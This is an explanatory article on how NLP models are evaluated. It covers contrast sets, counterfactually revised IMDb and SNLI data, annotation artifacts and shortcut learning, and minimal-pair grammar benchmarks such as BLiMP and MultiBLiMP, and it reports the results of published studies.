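# Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data

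## Why a high test score can mislead

A contrast set is a test item for a machine learning model, along with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. Counterfactually augmented data is made by applying the same kind of edit to training examples. Both methods come from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and took their present form in 2019 and 2020. They address a weakness in the usual way of testing models, which is that a model can score highly by relying on incidental patterns shared by its training and test data. This can't be detected from the score alone.

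### Training, gold labels and test sets

Supervised training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its output on many examples with known answers matches those answers as closely as possible. Most language models are first pre-trained to predict missing or following words in very large amounts of unlabeled text. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe two ways of adapting a pre-trained model to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labeled examples of that task. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the model a description of the task in words, sometimes with a few solved examples. To sort film reviews, someone could fine-tune a model on several thousand reviews marked "positive" or "negative", or paste a review into a large language model and ask which it is.

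An item's gold label is the answer that counts as correct, and a model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label. Developers measure accuracy on items they have held back from training, because a model may simply have memorised its training examples. Usually they gather one body of data and split it at random, which makes the held-back part an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that i.i.d. requires the same process to have generated and sampled both parts. Test items from a different source than the training items are out-of-distribution data. A public test set on which many developers compete is a benchmark.

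### Three recurring tasks

Sentiment analysis asks whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. The standard dataset, the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011), contains 50,000 reviews from the film website IMDb, half for training and half for testing. Its gold labels come from the reviewers' star ratings. Reviews that give seven or more out of ten are positive, those that give four or less are negative, and the dataset leaves out the rest. For example, a review complaining that a comedy "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" is negative. No film appears in both halves, so a model gains little from memorising the names of characters or actors, but it can still use other shortcuts, such as film genre.

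Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues showed about 2,500 crowd workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The workers produced 570,152 pairs. Four more annotators labeled about a tenth of them, and a label became gold if at least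 three of the five people, including the original writer, chose it. Of these pairs, 98% received a gold label, but all five people agreed on only 58%. Gold labels are therefore majority judgments, and some are open to dispute.

In yes/no reading comprehension, a model receives a question and a passage that contains the answer. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs each of 16,000 questions that people had typed into Google with a paragraph from Wikipedia. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, have won a Stanley Cup. The passage mentions that they reached the finals once and lost, so the gold label is "no". About 62% of the questions have the answer "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" scores about 62%. The best model in the original study reached 80.4%, and human annotators reached 90%.

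### Annotation artifacts

The always-yes program is easy to guard against, because anyone can count the labels. Subtler patterns entered SNLI through the way its workers wrote. Someone who must invent false captions for hundreds of photos of people doing things soon finds a sentence such as "The man is sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called these patterns annotation artifacts, meaning patterns left by the way people wrote a dataset that predict the label without being a reason for it. They suggest that "cat" is frequent in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs. Some artifacts came from the instructions, where the worked example included "animals" and "outdoors", and both became typical words of entailed hypotheses.

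The resulting skew is large. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI hypotheses were in contradictions, as were 84% of the occurrences of "cat" and all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that words like "sleeping" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. Nothing in the meaning of entailment requires this, since a photo of a child asleep in a car seat would entail "A child is sleeping".

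To measure how much such words reveal about the label, both 2018 studies trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The task should be nearly impossible without the premise, since the label describes a relation between two sentences. Always choosing the most common label gives about 34% accuracy on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67% with a classifier that used only single words and word pairs, and Poliak and colleagues reached 69% with a neural network. Poliak and colleagues tested ten NLI datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. On BoolQ, by contrast, Clark and colleagues found that models given only the question do very poorly. The people who wrote those questions did not know the answers, so they could not leave clues to them in the wording.

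Success on half the input does not always point to an artifact, though. One of the ten datasets contained hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can mark true without a premise, so the hypothesis-only model was relying partly on ordinary knowledge of the world. The same ambiguity also affects multiple-choice tests for large language models. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models that write out their reasoning can often pick the right option without seeing the question. In some of that reasoning they rely on shallow cues, but in some they infer the missing question and then answer it.

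Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap is consistent with full models, which see both sentences, also relying on the artifacts. It does not prove that they do, because items that defeat one classifier may be harder for other reasons, including doubtful gold labels. Deleting the offending items would not solve the problem, because each is correct on its own and the artifacts come from how words are distributed across the labels. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make "no" a sign of one of the other two labels.

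### Why an i.i.d. test set cannot reveal a shared shortcut

A random split distributes an artifact evenly between the training and test data. If "sleeping" marks contradictions in SNLI's training data, it marks them in the test data too, and a model that has learned the association scores higher because of it. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. The i.i.d. test pictures followed the same layout, so a perfect score was compatible with any of the three. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned position.

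Position is a spurious feature here, because it predicts the label in one data source but not in others. Shape is a robust feature, because its relation to the label holds across sources. Natural data also mix the two. Most photographed cows stand on grass, for example, and image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) suggest a causal test: a property's association with the label is spurious if changing the property would not affect which label applies. Moving a cow from grass to a beach does not change its label, so the association between grass and cows is spurious. Ordinary statistical training cannot distinguish spurious features from robust ones, because both help to predict the label.

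Geirhos and colleagues observe that larger datasets do not fix the problem, because a systematic bias persists however many examples the same process produces. A new test set made with the same procedure therefore contains the same artifacts.

A benchmark with artifacts may still show which of two models is better, but it is a poor guide to how well either can do the task. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that model rankings tend to carry over from one dataset to another even where accuracies do not. The SNLI results fit this pattern, since the three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested rank in the same order on the full test set and on its hard part. However, the essay adds that rankings have become less stable for large language models, whose training data outsiders cannot control.

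Those models still rely on the shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from two NLI datasets and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that crowd workers wrote in much the same way, systems that answer without reasoning first kept 36 to 72%. On ANLI, whose writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled strong models, they kept 14 to 29%. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), in a smaller test of 400 items per task.

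Memorisation of an old and widely copied benchmark could in principle explain the difference. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had language models write new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, and kept 368 that human readers had checked. Some items imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight large language models in the study, including Grok, kept more of their accuracy on the imitations than on the other items. When the experimenters instead removed the small grammatical words that carry the cues, the models kept more of their accuracy on the other items. Memorisation does not easily explain this reversal, which makes shortcuts a much more likely explanation.

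Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help either. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the original SNLI instructions. Classifiers that saw only these hypotheses reached 86 to 96% accuracy, while the same method reached 72% on the human-written corpus. GPT-4 often contradicted captions with the word "swimming", which appeared more than 16,000 times in its hypotheses, 92% of the time in contradictions.

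### A worked example: the genre classifier

Suppose a test set holds 500 reviews of horror films, 450 of them negative, and 500 reviews of romances, 450 of them positive. A classifier that looks only at genre, labeling every horror review negative and every romance review positive, is right 90% of the time. If the training reviews have the same skew, you can't tell from this accuracy that the classifier ignores the reviewers' opinions.

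Suppose an editor now rewrites each review just enough to reverse its verdict, without changing the genre. A horror film that was "tedious and never frightening" becomes "gripping and truly frightening". The classifier gives the same answers as before, even though every gold label has flipped.

| Reviews | Positive | Negative | Classifier's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror, original | 50 | 450 | negative | 450 of 500 |
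| Romance, original | 450 | 50 | positive | 450 of 500 |
| Horror, edited | 450 | 50 | negative | 50 of 500 |
| Romance, edited | 50 | 450 | positive | 50 of 500 |

A binary classifier that gives the same answer to an original example and its edited version never gets both right, because their gold labels differ. If it is right on 90% of the originals, it is right on only 10% of the edited versions. Whatever the skew, a classifier that is right on a share *p* of the originals is right on 1 − *p* of the edited versions, so it always scores exactly 50% over both together.

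Real classifiers use genre along with better evidence. When Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite IMDb reviews this way, they found that a simple classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Its accuracy was 80% on the original reviews and 51% on the rewritten ones. It would have scored 20% on the rewritten reviews if its answers had never changed, so it must have responded to some of the rewritten opinions. BERT, a pre-trained language model that they fine-tuned on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

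The genre classifier went wrong because its decision boundary, which divides all possible inputs by the label they receive, differs from the true one. The true boundary separates praise from complaint, while the classifier's separates romance from horror. The two agree for 900 reviews in the original test set because it contains few praised horror films or panned romances. They disagree on kinds of input that the data hardly cover. Gardner and colleagues concede that filling all such gaps in a dataset is impossible. They propose instead to start from existing test items and sample nearby inputs on the other side of the true boundary, and these become the edited items in a contrast set. An edited horror review crosses the boundary between complaint and praise without moving any closer to the one between horror and romance, so the classifier gives the same answer as before, which exposes the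 mismatch.

A model should change its answer when an edit changes the gold label, as when "fails to connect with the audience" becomes "connects with the audience", and keep its answer when the label stays the same, as when "film" becomes "movie". Adversarial examples exploit cases in which the model's answer changes despite an unchanged label.

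## Minimal pairs in linguistics and grammar tests of language models

A minimal pair is two items that differ in one small respect and call for different answers. English speakers accept "The cats annoy Tim" and reject "The cats annoys Tim", and the one letter that differs must account for the change in judgment. Linguists have long used such acceptability judgments to test the predictions of grammatical theories, as *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) recounts. They were comparing such sentences long before anyone edited test items for machines, and researchers now run the same comparison on language models.

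### Winograd schemas

In a Winograd schema, both sentences are grammatical, and changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2011, named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Like the genre classifier, a program that ignores the changed word gets exactly one sentence in each pair right, so it scores zero if both must be right. Designers of image and caption tests later borrowed the idea.

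The first system to beat chance on the original set scored 57.1%, in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 90.1% after fine-tuning. Davis and Morgenstern then co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), which declares their own test beaten and credits large pre-trained language models fine-tuned on similar problems. Few people took the scores as proof of common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares the test to the Turing test, since a system can exploit weaknesses in either without having human-level intelligence.

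*WinoGrande* (2019) scaled the idea up to about 44,000 items and replaced the pronoun with a blank. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how WinoGrande's makers tried to keep artifacts out. They gave each crowd worker a random topic from WikiHow to discourage repetitive sentences, and had other workers check that the items were hard but unambiguous. Then they trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discarded items that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. After several rounds, 12,282 items remained.

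This filter processes each item separately, so it can remove one item of a pair and keep the other. Statistical filtering thus partly replaced pairing, the original safeguard. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports early scores of 94% for people and 79.1% for the best model. GPT-4 later reached 87.5% with a few solved examples in its prompt.

### How a grammar test works

A Winograd item still poses a question. A grammar test can do without one, because a language model already assigns a probability to every sentence. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole. The product is tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

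log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

To test subject-verb agreement, an experimenter takes an acceptable sentence, "The keys to the cabinet are here", and makes an unacceptable partner by changing "are" to "is". The model scores both. With invented but plausible numbers (natural logarithms), the calculation looks like this:

| Sentence | "The keys to the cabinet" | Verb | "here" | Total |
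|---|---|---|---|---|
| … are here | −18.7 | −1.6 | −4.6 | −24.9 |
| … is here | −18.7 | −2.3 | −4.5 | −25.5 |

The acceptable sentence scores 0.6 higher, which makes it about 1.8 times as probable, so the pair counts as a success. The size of the margin doesn't matter. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence scores higher, and random guessing would give 50%.

The comparison has to stay within a pair because grammar is only one influence on a sentence's probability. Length and rare words lower it too, so a short ungrammatical sentence can easily be more probable than a long grammatical one. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that no fixed threshold could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because there are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot all stay above it.

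### Agreement across distracting nouns

The example of the keys and the cabinet comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). An LSTM is a neural network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. The researchers took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They trained an LSTM on 9% of the sentences to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, and tested it on 90%.

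The LSTM predicted the wrong number for the verb only 0.83% of the time. But a network that saw only the common nouns before the verb was wrong just 4.2% of the time. Most ordinary sentences hardly test grammar, because the subject is usually close to its verb and a rule such as "agree with the most recent noun" works. The exceptions contain attractors, which are nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". With four attractors, the LSTM's error rate rose to 17.6%, while that of the noun-only networks reached 84%. This gap shows that the LSTM had learned something about sentence structure, which its overall score could not have shown.

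Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM as an ordinary language model, with no grammatical labels, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. It chose the wrong form in 6.78% of sentences overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A larger model from Google, with about a billion parameters, chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. The researchers concluded that predicting the next word was not enough to learn such rules, but later models did learn them that way.

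They also tried to reduce errors by training the number-predicting LSTM only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb. Its error rate on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%. The same restriction slightly raised the error rate when the network's task was to judge whether whole sentences were grammatical.

Hard sentences are rare in natural text, so Marvin and Linzen built about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. They added reflexive pronouns ("themselves") and negative polarity items, words such as "ever" and "any" that normally need a negative context. They also scored whole sentences instead of just the verb. "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here" differ at the first word, but the second becomes unacceptable only at "ever". The table gives accuracies for an LSTM language model, a model based on counts of short word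 sequences, and people recruited online.

| Pair | LSTM | Word sequences | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs / laugh | 94% | 79% | 96% |
| The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 57% | 50% | 85% |
| The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| The senators embarrassed themselves / herself | 83% | 50% | 96% |
| No / Most students have ever lived here | 40% | 6% | 98% |

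Accuracy also depended on the choice of words. On the simplest agreement pairs, the LSTM was always right about "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time about "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) argued more generally that tests with a few hand-picked verbs measure models' grammatical ability inaccurately, since models still made agreement errors on unlikely verbs. It also found that models rarely make such errors when they generate text, because they mostly produce likely verbs.

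### BLiMP

*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, extended the test to most of the grammar in an English syntax textbook. To build it, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 kinds of contrast in 12 groups and generated 1,000 pairs of each kind from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Twenty people judged five pairs of each kind. Their majority vote matched the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and a single person matched it 88.6% of the time.

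The best model was GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, which scored 81.5%. It scored 99.6% on agreement between pronouns and nouns, against 97.5% for individual people. It did much worse on "islands", scoring 70.6% against 84.9% for people. Islands are the parts of a sentence from which English speakers can't move a question word. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is fine, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not. An LSTM scored 69.8% overall and below chance on islands.

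A high score on one kind of pair does not show that a model has learned the rule behind it. Every model did reasonably well when the unacceptable sentence combined "what" with a complete clause, but failed when it combined "that" with an incomplete one, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find", which lacks an object (the acceptable version is "Brett knew what many waiters find"). A model that had learned the general rule would get both kinds right, so Warstadt and colleagues advise drawing conclusions only from several related sets.

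Scoring whole sentences can mislead because common phrases raise a sentence's score. "Are numerous" is much more common than "is numerous", so a model could rank "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous" even if it gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats". Warstadt and colleagues compared the whole-sentence method with two others that score only the decisive word. The results differed on particular sets but were broadly similar overall.

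Another objection, raised in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), is that the templates often yield implausible sentences with little structural variety. Implausibility matters less than it might seem, since "Sam ran around some glaciers" is as odd as its ungrammatical partner. The lack of variety is a more serious problem, because a model could do well on 1,000 similar sentences and fail on others that follow the same rule.

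### Can word-sequence statistics solve the pairs?

A model can get some pairs right with little knowledge of grammar. In "The senator smiles and laughs", the sequence "smiles and laughs" is probably more frequent than "smiles and laugh", so a model could choose the right verb by counting word sequences. To check for this, Marvin and Linzen included an n-gram model, which uses such counts to estimate each word's probability from the few words before it. It reached 79% accuracy on two of the simplest kinds of agreement but stayed at or near 50% on most constructions.

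It was right on 6% of the simple negative polarity pairs and 60% of the longer ones. It presumably did badly on the simple ones because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". Word frequencies were therefore lowering some scores and raising others. Marvin and Linzen acknowledge that this makes the other models' results on these pairs, including the LSTM's 40%, hard to interpret.

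On BLiMP, a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news text scored 61.2% overall. The model predicts each word from only the four before it. Most pairs are too hard for it, but it reached 79.5% on irregular verb forms ("broke" against "broken") and scored higher than the LSTM on islands. Warstadt and colleagues also tested pairs in which an adjective separates the words that must agree, as in "that nice man" against "that nice men". Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points for the 5-gram model but only 3 to 5 for the neural models, so the neural models were not relying mainly on adjacent words.

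But these checks rule out only shortcuts based on short sequences of words. The noun-only networks of Linzen and colleagues used words from anywhere before the verb, and they would have seemed competent on a random sample of sentences. A test has to include cases in which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. When Warstadt and colleagues put an attractor between subject and verb, GPT-2's accuracy fell by 22 points.

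### Beyond English

*RuBLiMP* (2024) surveys the ways researchers have built similar benchmarks for other languages. The Chinese CLiMP adapts BLiMP's templates and translates its vocabulary. It contains 16 sets of 1,000 pairs, according to *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024). The Japanese JBLiMP takes its examples from linguistics publications. RuBLiMP itself alters real Russian sentences, excluding those that models may have seen in training.

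The broadest of these tests is *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), with 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. A program builds the pairs from sentences that linguists had already annotated with their grammatical structure. It finds a subject and its verb, looks up a form of the verb that disagrees with the subject, and swaps it in. Before making a swap, the program checks that the language requires agreement. In Dutch, 98.9% of verbs that follow a plural subject are plural, but in Turkish only 16.1% are, because the plural ending is optional. A singular verb would therefore also be grammatical in Turkish, so the program discards such cases.

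Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 language models. The best two, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Gemma 3 27B from Google, each averaged 90.2%. Several models scored 99% or more in English, though they were trained mainly on next-word prediction, which had seemed inadequate in 2016. Gemma averaged 98.0% on the tenth of languages most common on the web and 78.3% on the least common 60%. Small models trained on one language each did slightly better than Llama or Gemma, averaging 93.8% on the 70 languages for which they exist. The further training that turns a language model into a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

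Some errors came from how models split words into tokens rather than from grammar. If the correct verb form takes more tokens than the incorrect one, the probability of the correct sentence is a product of more terms, and the model is more likely to get the pair wrong. One possible correction is to divide each sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does for BLiMP.

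Agreement is also among the easier parts of grammar. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" and notes that models have scored as low as 17% on some Japanese pairs with long-range dependencies. The newest multilingual results, from October 2026, concern polarity items. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), six models averaged 66.7% on polarity pairs and 86.4% on agreement in Icelandic, and 80.7% and 90.3% in Slovak. Scores varied widely between models. Gemma 27B scored over 93% on the polarity pairs in both languages, while EuroLLM 9B, a model built for European languages, got only 3 of the 47 Icelandic pairs right. A model that simply lacked the rule would get about half right, so something else, perhaps word frequency again, must have biased EuroLLM towards the wrong sentences.

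### Probabilities or prompts?

All these tests use a model's probabilities directly. An alternative is to ask the model which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on six models, using 735 grammatical pairs from BLiMP and another collection, as well as other tasks. Direct probabilities nearly always gave higher accuracy. Prompts worked better with both sentences together than with one at a time. Hu and Levy argue that a prompt tests both whether a model can distinguish good sentences from bad and whether it can report the distinction in answer to a question, so a model that fails may lack only the second ability.

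In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) prompted three OpenAI models to say whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence. Half the sentences were ungrammatical. The models were right 57% of the time and said "yes" 75% of the time, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They often changed their answers when asked the same question again. People who judged the same sentences were more accurate and more consistent. Dentella and colleagues drew the broad conclusion that these models lack human-like language abilities.

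In reply, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) paired every sentence with a minimally different one and compared their probabilities. Two of the three models now scored at or near 100% on every construction except sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, where people were right only 47.1% of the time. The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67). When given the exact instructions that the human participants had received, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the people, but the two older models stayed near chance.

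Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that choosing the better of two sentences is a different task from the original one, which was judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They looked for a probability threshold that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the best one they found classified only 58 to 60% correctly. They also questioned the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results, because Hu and colleagues had accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer, where "C" stood for "correct".

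The threshold result is less damaging than it looks, because even a model with flawless grammar would give long sentences low probabilities. Marvin and Linzen had explained years earlier why no threshold could work. But Leivada and colleagues are right that success on pairs does not show that a model can judge a single sentence in isolation. Hu and colleagues also did not explain why the models' answers changed. Comparing probabilities cannot reveal such changes, because a model gives the same sentence the same probability every time. The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sided mostly with Hu and colleagues and concluded that the negative findings "should be strongly qualified".

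*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) later tested 21 models and found that direct probabilities were more accurate than prompts only in models below 70 billion parameters. In models of that size or larger, prompts were more accurate. Yet the two methods agreed only weakly on which items a model got right (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's prompted answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, so prompting does not seem to read out the same information.

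Two 2026 studies found larger advantages for prompts on pairs that test meaning in context. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", and prompts gave higher scores in nearly all models. It counted every "true" as correct, though, so a bias towards that answer could have raised the scores. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, avoided this problem by having models choose between two sentences. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Direct probabilities beat chance on such pairs in all 17 models he tested, but prompts did much better in the larger Gemma 4 models.

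Pasternak suspected that models rarely write stressed words in capitals, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison noisy. To test this, he marked the stress with random symbols. Accuracy fell under both methods, but proportionally more for direct probabilities, as he had predicted. He also tested the models without the context, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers had run without the premise. The larger models scored far higher with the context but still slightly above chance without it, so the pairs contained a small artifact.

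Researchers can't choose between the methods for many commercial models, because the companies don't share the probabilities. OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary words in one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

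## Counterfactual revisions written by crowd workers, 2019

A program can make a sentence ungrammatical by changing "are" to "is", but in 2019 no program could reliably turn a complaint about a film into praise while leaving the rest of the review alone, so Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to do it. Each edit produced a counterfactual revision, a text changed only as much as needed for a different label to apply. The revised IMDb reviews and SNLI sentence pairs served as both a test for existing classifiers and new training data.

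The idea had precursors. In 2007 Omar Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the passages that justified a label, deleted those passages, and trained a classifier to distinguish the original texts from what was left. In 2018 Kaiji Lu and colleagues used a program to swap gendered words, so that "the doctor ran because he is late" was paired with a version using "she". But deleting the evidence for one label does not supply evidence for another, and word swaps only work where someone can list the words in advance.

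### A causal meaning for "spurious"

Kaushik and colleagues test whether a feature is spurious by asking whether changing it would change the label. The test rests on a distinction from the study of causation. Two things can be associated because one affects the other, directly or through intermediate steps, or because a third thing affects both, which is called confounding. For example, a trip to the coast puts both sand and gulls into someone's photographs. They count an association as spurious if it comes from confounding alone.

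The usual way to separate the two cases is to intervene, changing one factor while holding the others fixed. That is hard with text, because no tool can split a review into a verdict, a genre and a style and adjust each separately. But a person can roughly do this when told to reverse the verdict and change nothing else. Kaushik and colleagues took only inspiration from causality for this procedure and did not use its mathematics.

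*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalises the requirement that a model's predictions should not change when irrelevant parts of the input do. How to train such a model, and how well it will do on data from other sources, depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A reviewer's opinion shapes the words of a review, for instance, whereas a moderator judges a comment that has already been written.

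*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defines spurious correlations more strictly, arguing that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. On this view, even "amazing" should not indicate the label by itself, because it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. By the 2019 account, "amazing" can be a legitimate sign of a positive review, since an editor who reverses the verdict will often have to change it. Counterfactual revision therefore aims to stop models from relying on words like "horror", while still letting them use words like "amazing".

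### How the workers revised the texts

The workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Kaushik and colleagues admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. Each worker saw a text and a target label, and had to revise the text so that the label described it accurately, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The final datasets contain edits by 518 of the 713 people who took part.

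For sentiment analysis, the researchers excluded the longest 20% of IMDb reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. For 60 reviews, neither revision was acceptable. For each of the remaining 2,440, the researchers chose one accepted revision at random. They then split the reviews into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation (used to adjust settings during development) and 488 for testing.

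They found eight common kinds of edit, including these:

| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing modifiers | "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating" | "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" |
| Recasting a fact as a hope | Atlantis "is fantastic" | Atlantis "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Changing the rating | "one of the worst ever scenes … 3 stars out of 10" | "one of the wildest ever scenes … 8 stars out of 10" |

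Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, found that the tokens workers inserted, deleted or replaced came to about 14% of a review's length. Two workers rarely made the same edit to a review. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed only 25.5%, and this overlap fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. One worker's edits are therefore enough to reverse a review's verdict, but the passages the worker left alone may also express an opinion.

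SNLI needed more revisions per item because it has three labels and two sentences to edit. Each original pair gained four revisions: workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels while keeping the premise, and separately rewrote the premise in the same way while keeping the hypothesis. Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis "Students are indoors" (entailment) became "Students are on the soccer field" (contradiction). In another pair, the premise described a man standing on a river bank, and the hypothesis was "He is fishing" (neutral). A worker turned this into a contradiction by revising the premise so that the man stood there "with only a camera".

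Three other workers then checked the label of each revised pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept an original only if all four of its revisions were valid, which removed about 9% of the data and left 2,266 originals with 9,064 revisions. Some labels are still debatable. The premise "A woman is reading something about scissors" is labeled as contradicting "A woman uses a tool", although she could be doing both.

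### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained the same models on original reviews, on revised reviews and on both to test whether classifiers relied on spurious features. The linear model is a simple classifier that weights words, and the Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original test reviews, then on the revised ones.

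| Training reviews | Linear model | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

Models trained on the revised reviews score about 90% on them, so the revisions are not simply harder. Models trained on either set lose accuracy on the other, which suggests that each set contains patterns that fail in the other. Training on more original reviews helped only a little. With 19,000 of them, the linear model reached 60.9% on the revisions, while naive Bayes, another method based on word counts, fell from 47.3% to 42.8%.

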